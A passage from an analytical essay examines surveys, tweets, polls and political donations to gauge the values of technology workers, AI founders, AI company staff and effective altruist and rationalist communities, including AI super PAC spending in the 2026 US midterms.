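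That reading is plausible, but the questions only partly test it. The three universalism descriptions are about equal treatment for everyone in the world, listening to people who are different and caring for nature. None requires a choice between compatriots and foreigners, unlike the question American founders answered about jobs at home and living standards abroad. A lower benevolence score also doesn't necessarily mean that developers are indifferent to their friends. In 2012, loyalty to friends had the highest average of all 21 descriptions, at 5.09 out of 6, while being rich had the lowest, at 3.10. So developers could care somewhat less about loyalty than other Europeans and still rank it near the top. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that most social groups rank the ten values in a similar order, although individuals differ greatly.

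The conference version also found that technology workers, and developers in particular, put more weight on self-enhancement. This result would matter most to anyone worried about concentrated power, but it is also the least certain. Be'ery and Epstein presented it as an early finding, and the abstract of the published article lists openness, individualism and universalism but not self-enhancement. Self-enhancement also combines the desire for achievement with the desire for control over others, so a developer who wants a brilliant career could score high on achievement without necessarily wanting control over anybody.

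### How much of the gap is age and education

Technology workers are disproportionately young, educated, affluent and male. When Be'ery and Epstein adjusted for age, gender, education and income, the differences from the public shrank, so these demographics explain part of the gap. The abstract calls developers "substantively different" but does not quantify the difference. The survey's general results give some idea of how much age alone could contribute.

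Across all respondents in 2012, age had a correlation of −0.32 with stimulation and 0.32 with tradition. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) The standard deviation of age was about 18 years. If developers were on average ten years younger than other respondents (an invented figure), their age would predict a stimulation score about 0.17 standard deviations higher and a tradition score lower by the same amount. Education would shift the scores in the same direction, though less strongly. A modest gap in openness could therefore come entirely from the age and education of the people who take these jobs.

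Universalism is harder to explain this way. It rises with age (a correlation of 0.21) and is almost unrelated to years of education. A young workforce should therefore be less universalist than the public, but technology workers are more universalist. Something else about them or their work must be responsible, although the survey can't show whether they held this value before they took the job or acquired it there.

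### Policy preferences and trust in institutions

People's values only weakly predict their politics. In the 2012 data, universalism had the strongest positive correlation with accepting immigrants of any value, but it was only 0.11, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in people's answers. Noise in the scores lowers the correlation, but even a much higher one would leave most of the variation unexplained. Researchers who want to know technology workers' policy attitudes have to study those attitudes separately.

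*Let this sink in* (Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2025) used the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which also covers countries outside Europe, to study technology workers' views on cultural and economic policy and their trust in the establishment. The cultural liberalism that earlier studies had found among American technology workers mostly appeared in other countries too, but the Americans' economic preferences and hostility to the establishment did not. Developers again held more extreme views than either their colleagues in technology or other professionals.

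The American comparison comes partly from a study of employees in the United States by Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling, who both work at the Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden. In the institute's *Unique values among workers in tech*, Selling describes technology workers as left-liberal, meaning that they favour social equality, redistribution and environmental protection. They also hold the most anti-establishment views of employees in any sector, including rejection of mainstream media and criticism of the two-party system.

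The institute has described the left-liberal result in two ways. Its press release, *Why AI is so alert to racism*, claims that technology workers sympathise with left-wing values more than employees in any other sector, and cites their disproportionate support for Bernie Sanders in 2020. In the interview, Selling says that employees in arts and entertainment are more liberal, which is the safer claim. Support for Sanders is also hard to interpret, because someone might have backed him to redistribute wealth, to annoy the Democratic establishment, or both.

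Both the European and American studies find that technology workers are socially liberal and that the job matters. Selling attributes the unusual profile to the technology profession rather than to technology firms, which fits the finding that European developers differ from others in the industry.

The disagreement over economics and the establishment may be real, or it may come partly from how these attitudes were measured. Criticism of the American two-party system has no obvious equivalent in most of Europe, and redistribution means something different in a country that already has universal health care and high taxes. European technology workers may resemble other people in their countries on these questions, so the absence of the American pattern does not show that they are right-wing or especially trusting. Be’ery and colleagues have since described European technology workers as politically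 distinct from their American counterparts.

### Employees as stand-ins for AI leaders

Developers are the closest large group to the research staff of AI companies, but they are only a rough proxy. A researcher at a leading laboratory has gone through years of further selection, and may have chosen the job because of beliefs about AI that most developers don't share. The survey data also end with the 2020 round, before the AI boom drew many new people into the field.

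Founders and executives are even further away. In the American study, the ideological gap between technology leaders and their employees was the fourth largest among eighteen sectors. The leaders were less conservative than leaders in other industries, but well to the right of their own staff. The Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics* notes that workers at Meta, Alphabet and Apple had overwhelmingly backed Democratic candidates with their donations, while the heads of all three companies flanked Donald Trump at his 2025 inauguration. Attending an inauguration may reflect business caution more than values, but the employees' donations did not predict the chief executives' public conduct.

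Technology employees are a better guide to founders' openness to change than to their other values. American founders mostly preferred independence and curiosity to obedience and good manners in a child, and European developers also lean towards openness. The two groups live on different continents, do different jobs and answered different questions, so the agreement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one survey. Employees' economic attitudes are a much less reliable guide to those of founders. They differ even between American and European employees, and American founders combine support for redistribution with an unusual dislike of labour regulation.

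Employees' answers are probably the most misleading guide to founders' values on self-enhancement, because people who seek to run large companies are likely to care more about success and authority than the people who work for them. Even with many founders in the sample, researchers could not have learned much about this from the survey's old power score, which combined wanting wealth with wanting to be obeyed. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) describe a new version of the scale in *Revision and Cross-cultural Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*. The survey adopted this version for its 2025–26 round, and it has a separate question for each. Its scores are not directly comparable with the old ones, but researchers could use it to see whether developers differ from the public in wanting power over others or only in wanting money.

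Employees' values may also affect AI directly. Selling considers it plausible that technology firms have to listen to their staff, because skilled employees have more influence over corporate decisions, and cites ChatGPT's sensitivity to racism and sexism as an example. This is weak evidence, since a company worried about bad publicity would have trained its chatbot this way whatever its engineers thought.

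## What leading founders say in public and where AI money goes in politics

The richest people in technology rarely answer researchers' questions. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached everyone on Forbes magazine's 2017 list of the 100 richest for *A class for itself?* and got one interview, so they studied what these people publish instead. Political donations are another source of evidence, since American law requires campaigns and many political groups to name their donors. Both kinds of evidence cover people whom surveys miss. But tweets and donations are often public acts, and the people who make them usually have something to gain from how others see them.

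### Tweets and pledge letters

Of the 100 people on the list, 94 were men and half were American. Thirty had verified English-language accounts on Twitter, now X. Brockmann and colleagues downloaded 49,790 of their tweets in late 2018 and early 2019, along with the same number from a random sample of American users.

A computer then scored the tweets by counting words from fixed lists, ignoring grammar and context. The researchers built their lists for merit and democracy from a thesaurus. The lists for power, money, achievement, religion and emotion came from LIWC, a dictionary that psychologists designed for this kind of analysis.

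| Measure | Technology elite | American Twitter users |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets with a merit word | 4,633 | 2,267 |
| Achievement words | 19,431 | 9,439 |
| Tweets with a democracy word | 1,359 | 710 |
| Correlation between power and money words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between power and democracy words | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Correlation between money and democracy words | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Brockmann and colleagues conclude that the technology elite has a more meritocratic view of the world, meaning a belief that rewards should go to talent and effort. The word counts are weak evidence for this. The merit list includes "value", "plus", "rate" and any word beginning with "great", which was one of the two words the elite used most, so congratulating a "great team" counted as talking about merit. The separate achievement list is a useful check and gives a similar result, but people who run companies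 will write about success more often than others, whatever they think about who deserves it.

The democracy list has the same problem. It includes "popular" and words for conferences and conventions, so an invitation to a software conference would count. The elite's tweets also contained more words about power and money than other people's, but people can write about power without wanting it.

Brockmann and colleagues claim that the elite denies a link between money and democracy. They call this logically inconsistent because the elite's tweets link power with both money and democracy. But money and democracy can each correlate with power without correlating with each other. Given correlations of 0.21 between power and money and 0.11 between power and democracy, the correlation between money and democracy could be anything from about −0.95 to 0.99, so the observed 0.01 involves no contradiction.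 The link was tiny among ordinary users too, since a correlation of 0.05 accounts for only 0.25% of the variation. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the elite's pattern reflects belief or strategic communication.

Software correctly classified tweets as coming from the elite or from ordinary users about 80% of the time. Yet the topics and emotions the researchers measured together explained only 5% of the difference between the groups. Much of what distinguishes the elite's tweets is probably subject matter, such as the names of their companies. The researchers also seem to have counted each tweet as separate evidence in their significance tests, although all the elite's tweets came from 30 accounts.

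The researchers also compared letters by 17 technology billionaires who signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth, with letters by other signatories. The technology billionaires used religious words about half as often and centred their letters on words such as "education", "work" and "social", whereas the other signatories wrote more about business, family and life. The study is less clear about whether technology billionaires are unusually keen to improve the world. According to its abstract, they did not differ from other very rich people in promising to "make the world a better place", but its discussion section describes their vision as more expansive and positive. In the mission statements of 60 technology billionaires' foundations, neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words, even though education and research were the main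 themes.

Pledge letters are written for publication to announce the writer's generosity, and public relations staff may write some of the tweets. Brockmann and colleagues reply that rich people outside technology can afford the same help and still tweet differently, and that hired writers presumably express their clients' views. This is a fair defence of the claim that technology billionaires present themselves in a distinctive way, but it doesn't show that they believe what they publish or reveal the opinions they keep private. Ordinary users have less to lose from a careless tweet, so some of the difference between the groups may come from the billionaires' greater caution.

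### Palantir's statements put to the public

Pollsters can ask the public whether it agrees with an elite text instead of guessing at the text's meaning. In April 2026 the polling company YouGov took 22 statements from the X feed of Palantir, which sells AI and data analysis software to companies and government agencies, including in defence. YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) reports whether 1,120 adult US citizens agreed with them. The respondents came from a panel of volunteers, and the sample was weighted to resemble the country. The margin of error is four points. The table paraphrases each statement and gives percentages, which may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

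| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a US Marine needs a better rifle or better software, we should build it | 62 | 14 | 24 |
| AI weapons will be built, so the question is who builds them and why | 60 | 12 | 29 |
| Our society is too eager to see its enemies fall | 60 | 17 | 23 |
| No country has advanced progressive values more than the United States | 58 | 20 | 22 |
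| American power has made a very long peace possible | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| Too much caution in public life is corrosive | 57 | 15 | 28 |
| People who look to politics for a sense of self will be disappointed | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| A ruling class must deliver growth and security to be forgiven its decadence | 55 | 14 | 32 |
| We must rebel against the tyranny of apps | 53 | 21 | 25 |
| Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the nation | 52 | 20 | 29 |
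| Silicon Valley must help to tackle violent crime | 52 | 19 | 29 |
| We should show more grace to people in public life | 48 | 22 | 30 |
| Exposing public figures' private lives drives talent out of government | 47 | 20 | 33 |
| We must resist elite intolerance of religious belief | 47 | 21 | 31 |
| We should applaud people, such as Musk, who build where markets have failed to act | 44 | 25 | 31 |
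| Some cultures have produced wonders and others are regressive | 43 | 25 | 32 |
| A business that paid its staff as the government does would struggle to survive | 42 | 23 | 35 |
| AI will replace atomic weapons as the basis of deterrence | 41 | 25 | 34 |
| We must resist a hollow pluralism | 38 | 20 | 41 |
| National service should be a universal duty | 37 | 38 | 25 |
| Free societies need hard power, which will be built on software | 35 | 26 | 39 |
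| Germany and Japan should no longer be held back militarily | 28 | 31 | 41 |

On average across the 22 statements, 49% of respondents agreed, 21% disagreed and 30% weren't sure. More people agreed than disagreed with 20 of the statements. The two exceptions were close to ties, and both involved demanding proposals. One was for universal service, which might mean conscription, and the other was for undoing decades of military restraint in Germany and Japan.

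These figures probably overstate how much the public shares Palantir's outlook. Respondents saw only Palantir's side of each question, so people's tendency to agree with any statement may inflate agreement here too. Strong agreement never rose above 29%. Most of the statements also combine several claims. Someone might accept that America's adversaries will build AI weapons and still think that America shouldn't, but the poll didn't offer that answer. The long, abstract wording may explain many of the "not sure" answers. On the engineers' duty to defend the nation, 35% of people without a degree were unsure, compared with 17% of graduates.

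Americans' views also differed by age and party. Among people aged 65 and over, 70% accepted that duty, compared with 39% of those aged 30 to 44. Among Republicans, 62% accepted it, compared with 50% of Democrats.

YouGov asked the public about statements from a text, but nobody put the same statements to technology leaders in general. Several of the statements criticize Silicon Valley, so other founders might agree with them less than the public does. The poll does show that many Americans are sympathetic to one company's patriotic and pro-military outlook. People in other countries might react differently to praise of American power.

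### Who moved right between 2016 and 2024

In 2023 Malhotra asked whether technology elites would try to change the Democratic Party from within or leave it, a choice the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" or "exit". Under Barack Obama they had used voice, supporting the party on most issues while pulling it to the right on regulation. Malhotra thought this might end because the Biden administration had sued Google for alleged monopoly practices, and many technology leaders had objected to Covid restrictions, new racial equity policies and limits on free speech. But they did not fit well with the Republicans either. Malhotra expected them to work outside the parties and perhaps lose influence.

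In 2016 the investor Peter Thiel stood out in Silicon Valley by speaking at the Republican convention. By the summer of 2024 the Valley's public support was "a lot more mixed", the venture capitalist Bradley Tusk told Fortune (2024). Semafor's *How Trump won, and Biden lost, part of Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that the investor Marc Andreessen, Elon Musk and the entrepreneur David Sacks were among those who pledged money to Donald Trump's campaign that July. The Washington Post found big swings in political giving by the 100 richest Americans. The newspaper, as quoted by FlowingData (2025), attributes the shift among technology's richest to anger at the Biden administration's policing of their industry, as well as to libertarian ideals and business interests.

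Even among the largest donors, the move toward Trump was only partial. Business Insider reports that Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, announced support for Trump but also gave money to Kamala Harris's campaign. Before Biden withdrew, eight of his campaign's top twenty contributors came from Silicon Valley, according to The New York Review of Books.

Employees' donations shifted much less. Business Insider found that about 90% of staff donations at Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Netflix and Google went to Democrats in 2018. The Information found that the Republican share at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta was 8% in 2018, 5% in 2020 and 15% in the 2022 midterm cycle. That share tripled after 2020, but Democrats still received most of the money. In 2024, after Musk had spent more than $75 million on Trump and other Republicans, Semafor's *Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics*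 reported that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX had given overwhelmingly to Democrats, mostly in small amounts.

Dollar totals can hide this difference. If 10,000 employees had each given $1,000 to Democrats and Musk had given $75 million to Republicans, Republicans would have received 88% of the money, all of it from one of the 10,001 donors. Following the same donors over time is a better way to measure how many changed sides. Los Angeles Times (2024) did this for Silicon Valley residents and found that about 3% of those who had given to a Democratic nominee in 2016 or 2020 gave to Trump in the next election. The analysis was published in June 2024, before the best-known endorsements, and it doesn't count people who stopped giving to Democrats without giving to Trump.

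*Even as tech bosses swing to the right* (Riccardi, 2025) reports that Santa Clara County, which covers most of Silicon Valley, chose Harris over Trump by 68% to 28% in 2024. The county had swung eight points towards Trump since 2020, but so had California as a whole, so the technology industry is not needed to explain the swing. In San Francisco, Trump's share rose from 9.3% in 2016 to 15.3% in 2024. Most people in both places do not work in technology, so county results are only a rough guide to how technology workers vote.

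The claim that Silicon Valley moved right is therefore true of some very large donors and mostly false of employees. Nobody knows whether it is true of founders in general, because there is no survey from 2024 to compare with the one from 2017.

Donors can also change parties without changing their values. Founders already disliked labour regulation when most of them backed Hillary Clinton. A donor who held the same view in 2024 might have switched because the Democrats had become more hostile to the industry, or because Republicans were courting it by promising to limit AI regulation.

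### The 2026 midterms

By 2026 some AI leaders were funding politics without choosing a party. They gave to super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of these committees dominated, each with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 to promote light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million. According to Mission Local, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave a combined $50 million to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC.

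Public First formed a few months later to oppose it and to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First's super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million in total, according to official filings cited in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic later gave the nonprofit more money on condition that none of it went to elections.

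The table uses the totals in PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, which cover outside spending reported up to 11 November 2026.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Lighter regulation | Stronger regulation |
| Spent for and against candidates | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Spent on Alex Bores | $8.2 million against | $15.0 million for |

Other totals are larger, partly because they count different things. Stan gives $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 races, using a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI companies and their leaders to industry-affiliated political groups at more than $180 million. These figures can't be added together because the same money can be counted when a donor gives it, when a committee receives it and when the committee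 spends it, as White explains in *Tech Influence Watch*.

More than a third of the two networks' spending went on one candidate, Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. He ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 and lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote and then pledged to pursue the same AI agenda, according to Fortune (2026). Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but the winner also supported AI regulation. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because the two leading candidates agreed about it.

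After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculates that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular the industry had become. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for a South Carolina Senate seat. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). By then even Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

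A group's win rate is a poor measure of public support for its cause, because the group can raise that rate by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The midterms partly fit Malhotra's prediction. By late October, pro-industry AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The industry has neither pressed its case within one party nor moved fully to the other. It is harder to say whether it has lost influence. Its largest election efforts failed, but Campaign Legal Center argues that its earlier gifts to Trump's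 inauguration and administration had already given it influence over policy.

### Staff who paid for the other side

Some OpenAI employees donated in support of Bores, the candidate their company's president was spending money to defeat. Mission Local examined federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 and found that 16 OpenAI employees had given $86,000 directly to Bores. Two more gifts totalling $205,000 went to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supported him, and a member of the technical staff gave $200,000 to another pro-Bores group. These gifts total about $490,000, roughly 1% of what the Brockmans gave to their two causes.

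Anthropic's employees and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the same side. Forty-five employees gave Bores $254,000 directly, and five gave Public First $2.2 million, more than twice what Amodei gave. Google DeepMind employees gave at least $320,000 to federal races, but $250,000 of that was one engineer's gift to Public First.

These gifts are good evidence that senior people at the same AI company can want opposite things from government, but much weaker evidence of what most staff want. The donors are a small minority, and many of the largest donors at OpenAI appear to work on AI safety, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Staff who think AI needs no new laws may have had less reason to give.

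The gifts also don't prove a conflict of values, since Brockman and the employees who supported Bores might disagree only about how dangerous AI will be or whether state laws would help. Public First's leader, Brad Carson, told CNBC that powerful models have "a lot of benefits" and "a lot of dangers", and most people at either network could agree with that without changing their values.

### What donors care about and what they hope to get

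Donations are better evidence of priorities than tweets because they cost money. Transformer found that Anthropic's staff had given more than $880,000 directly to political campaigns by the end of March 2026. About a third went to Bores and to Scott Wiener, a Californian who had written AI safety bills. Donors who only wanted to help Democrats would probably have spread their money more widely.

How strongly donors feel is harder to judge, because the size of a gift partly depends on their wealth. A gift of $25 million is 1% of a $2.5 billion fortune, just as $500 is 1% of $50,000. The law also limits direct gifts to $3,500 per election. The median direct gift from Anthropic's staff was exactly that amount, so without the limit, many of them might have given more.

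Political advertisements can also conceal their funders' purpose. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that before a Texas primary, Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for an advertisement promoting Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". It praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI. Anyone who judged the donors' values by the advertisement would conclude that they were committed Trump supporters, but the same network was also funding Democrats.

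Some gifts buy access or protection. Riccardi reports that Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund after Trump had threatened to imprison him. Zuckerberg may have given the money more out of fear than belief. Companies have similar motives. Anthropic's support for regulation is consistent with its stated concern about safety, but rules close to its existing practices might also cost it less than they would cost its rivals.

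Donation records leave out many people, because they name individual donors only once their gifts reach $200, and nonprofits that spend on elections can often keep their donors secret. People who give little may still care a great deal. Altman's donations, which included $7,000 to a Democratic senator who had introduced an AI safety bill, came to far less than Brockman's, but as OpenAI's chief executive he has other ways to influence policy.

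Transformer suggests that staff at AI companies give so much partly because of effective altruism and partly because they are very highly paid. Several of Bores's other donors worked for organisations close to the movement, including 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. But the official records list donors' employers and occupations, not their moral views or whether they are effective altruists.

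## Surveys that effective altruists and rationalists run on themselves

Effective altruists and rationalists have surveyed their own communities about politics, religion, ethics and AI for more than ten years. Almost none of the respondents have a say over any AI company, but the surveys are still useful because some members of these communities went on to study, fund or build advanced AI.

Effective altruists' main causes include global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of AI. Many rationalists joined their community through essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky on LessWrong or by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. The two communities overlap, but many people belong to only one. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists and another 31% "sorta" did. About half felt they belonged at least partly to the AI alignment community, which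 tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend.

### Presence in AI organisations

Evidence that members work in AI organisations consists mostly of examples. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, whom the writers' company, AE Studio, recruited through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. At least one respondent worked at each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others came from independent safety organisations such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. No respondent named a government safety institute as their employer, but naming one was optional. Among funders, the clearest link is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which was planning in 2024 to double its spending on global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

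None of this shows what share of an AI company's staff belongs to either community, and nobody appears to have measured it. A single OpenAI researcher who reads LessWrong is enough to put OpenAI on the list. About 15% of respondents to the LessWrong census (41 people) worked in AI or studied it, but that doesn't show what share of people in AI are rationalists. If a community of 5,000 people had 15% of its members in AI, those 750 people could fill every safety team at the leading companies and still be a tiny fraction of the industry.

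### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to the movement, runs the EA Survey. The 2024 edition had 2,078 respondents, about 40% fewer than in 2022. Of these respondents, 69% were men, 26% were women, and 75% were white. Their average age was 32. Of those who named a university they had attended, almost 80% had been to one of the world's top 200 and almost 30% to one of the top 25.

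Politically, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and 4.5% on the right or centre-right, while 7% called themselves libertarians. A smaller share chose "left" than in 2022 and a larger share chose "centre-left", although both groups had shrunk in number. At least some of this change came from members describing themselves differently, though their values had not necessarily changed. Of the 228 people who chose "left" in 2022 and answered again, 27% had moved to "centre-left". Some left-wing members may also have quit after scandals such as the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, but people on the left were only slightly more likely not to answer again (77%) than those on the centre-left (73%) or in the centre (74%).

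The survey has limited space, so it does not include questions about religion every time. It last did so in 2022, when answers had changed little since 2019. The 2024 survey covered diet instead, and 25.5% of respondents were vegan and 20% vegetarian, far more than in the general population. Diet may be better evidence of a value than a stated opinion, because a vegan gives something up every day. Some people avoid meat for their health or the climate, but other answers also suggest that respondents feel moral concern for an unusually wide range of beings. On average, they leaned towards agreeing that there is more than a 10% chance that ants can have experiences such as pain.

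### Which causes they put first

The survey also asks how much of the movement's resources each cause should get, on a scale from none to "top priority". Global health and poverty was clearly ahead in 2015. It still received the most top-priority answers in 2019, followed by climate change and then AI risk, according to *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*. Support for most causes peaked in 2020 and has since fallen. Only AI risk and animal welfare have gained support steadily since the survey first included them.

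By 2024 AI risk had caught up with global health as a priority for effective altruists. Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents rated each a top or near-top priority. The figure was 62% for biosecurity (preventing engineered or natural pandemics), a little over a third for climate change and 19% for mental health. Animal welfare divided respondents more than biosecurity did. More of them made it their top priority (21%, compared with 15%), but its average rating was lower.

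A person's involvement in the movement predicted these priorities far better than age, sex or ethnicity did. More engaged respondents rated AI risk and animal welfare higher, and global health and climate change lower, than less engaged respondents did. When asked to divide the movement's resources, more engaged respondents gave 39% to longtermist causes (those based on the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority) and 30% to near-term causes that help people. Less engaged respondents gave 30% to longtermist causes and 46% to these near-term causes. Moss and Schmiess had already found in the 2020 survey that support for longtermist causes rose with engagement.

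The sample is self-selected, and the survey team suspects that less engaged members are less likely to respond. If so, the results overstate the whole movement's support for work on AI risk. They may better reflect the views of members who take jobs in AI safety, who are likely to be more engaged. Engaged members may have held their priorities before getting involved or adopted them as a result.

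Putting AI risk first also doesn't reveal a person's values, since someone who expects AI to kill many people within ten years might do so purely for the sake of people alive today. To separate values from expectations about AI, the survey included a question on whether the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but responses formed two clusters, one leaning towards agreement and the other towards disagreement. People who agreed tended to rate AI risk higher, which suggests that values play a part. People who rejected the idea that the movement should defer to mainstream experts also tended to rate it higher, but that looks more like a predisposition than a value.

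Respondents who rated AI risk highly also gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as others did. This is weaker evidence about their values than it seems, because the longtermist option was labelled as including global catastrophic risks. Someone who worried only about what AI might do in the next ten years would have put the money there too.

### Astral Codex Ten readers and the American public

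Scott Alexander surveys the readers of Astral Codex Ten, and 5,975 people took part in early 2025 (Astral Codex Ten, *ACX Survey Results 2025*, 2025). Several questions resemble ones in the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American adults. Since 1975 the GSS has used a full probability sample, which selects people at random instead of relying on volunteers (Morgan, *Response Rates and Representativeness*, 2020). Its response rate fell more than its overseers expected in 2016 and 2018, but it is still a much better guide to the public than an open survey.

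| | Astral Codex Ten readers, 2025 | American adults, GSS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38 | 50 |
| Male | 88% | 45% |
| White | 87% | 70% |
| Graduate or professional degree | 51% | 14% |
| No religion | 77% | 27% |
| Democrat | 65% | 28% |
| Republican | 10% | 26% |
| Independent | 3% | 44% |
| Other political affiliation | 22% | 3% |

These figures come from an informal comparison that relied heavily on AI-written code. Women make up 55% of the GSS column, so it probably uses raw answers without the usual statistical weights. Errors of a few points are therefore likely, but they are too small to explain the 50-point gap in religion.

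Education alone cannot explain that gap. About 36% of the Americans had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 88% of the readers. Even if every American without a religion were a graduate, only 27/36, or 75%, of American graduates would have no religion. A group with the readers' mix of education would then be 0.88 × 75, or 66%, non-religious, still well short of the readers' 77%. Plenty of Americans without degrees have no religion, so education must explain much less of the gap than this.

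Upbringing doesn't explain much of the gap either. About 66% of readers came from Protestant or Catholic families, compared with 79% of Americans who were Protestant or Catholic at 16. Most of the gap must come from readers who left their family's religion. Some of it may reflect where readers live, because many aren't American. Almost 75% of respondents were in six English-speaking countries, including Britain and Australia, according to one reader's tally on Astral Codex Ten.

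The gap in party politics is harder to measure. The GSS found that 44% of Americans were independents, while the blog's survey found only 3% of readers were, a difference that must partly reflect how each survey presented the options. A fairer comparison counts only people who picked one of the two main parties, of whom 87% of readers and 52% of the public were Democrats. Astral Codex Ten reports that Donald Trump's favourability among readers rose from 4.3% to 7.4% after the 2024 election.

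The informal comparison also tried to put both groups on one liberal-to-conservative scale by ranking readers against one another and spreading the ranks across the GSS scale. This places the middle reader near the middle of the American scale whatever that reader believes. A community of committed socialists would have come out as moderate, so the result is useless for comparing the groups.

Differences in wording can even reverse a finding. In the GSS, 68% of respondents were somewhat or extremely worried about AI taking over many jobs. In the blog's survey, 43% of readers were that worried about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Because the questions differ, the two figures can't be compared, and they don't show that the public worries more about AI than a community that took up the subject early. Another 35% of the blog's readers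 were not very worried or not worried at all, so reading a blog that often discusses AI risk evidently doesn't mean accepting its author's view.

### The LessWrong census

The latest LessWrong census with published results ran over the winter of 2024–25 and had only 279 respondents. About half lived in the United States and 92% were male at birth. When asked to choose one political label, 36% chose "liberal", 28% "libertarian", 18% "social democrat" and 5% "conservative". Libertarians were about four times as common as in the EA Survey. The two surveys offered different options, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rationalists and effective altruists should not be treated as one political group.

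They are further from the American public on religion than the blog's readers are. About 89% were atheists or agnostics, and 9% believed in a god, with varying commitment. They also have unusual attitudes to death. About 5% had signed up or were finishing the paperwork for cryonics, which means having their bodies frozen in the hope that future medicine could revive them. Another 25% said they would like to sign up but hadn't got around to it or couldn't where they lived.

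The census also asks about ethical theory, which national surveys seldom do. Most respondents (62%) accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Another 15% favoured virtue ethics, which emphasises good character, and 8% favoured deontology, which holds that some duties and prohibitions apply even when breaking them would do more good. The shares were almost the same a year earlier, when twice as many people answered. No matching figure exists for the public, and most people have probably never chosen between these theories. Respondents who favour consequentialism may still keep promises and refuse to lie much as other people do.

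The census's main question about AI was the year in which respondents expected the Singularity, roughly the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world beyond recognition. The median answer was 2040, with a quarter of respondents saying 2032 or earlier and a quarter 2060 or later. Respondents would probably give earlier dates now, because AI has advanced so quickly since the census. Newer results are scarce. The organiser closed another census in January 2026, the EA Survey seems to have skipped 2025, and Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists no new survey among the blog's posts from the first months of that year.

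Self-selection is easiest to see in this survey. Some 41% of respondents had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's very long series of essays on rationality. More than a quarter had written a post that reached the site's front page, which cannot be true of its users in general. The number of respondents has also varied widely, from 3,083 in 2016 to 61 in 2020, so an apparent trend may only reflect who heard about the survey that year. The rise in respondents' age does look real. The average was 27 in every census from 2009 to 2014, according to *2022 Survey Results*, and had reached 32 by 2024. The EA Survey found a similar rise over the same decade.

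### Personality and moral measures

In 2024, AE Studio went beyond labels such as "liberal" or "consequentialist" and gave standard psychological questionnaires to the alignment researchers and to about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. It donated $40 to charity for each eligible response.

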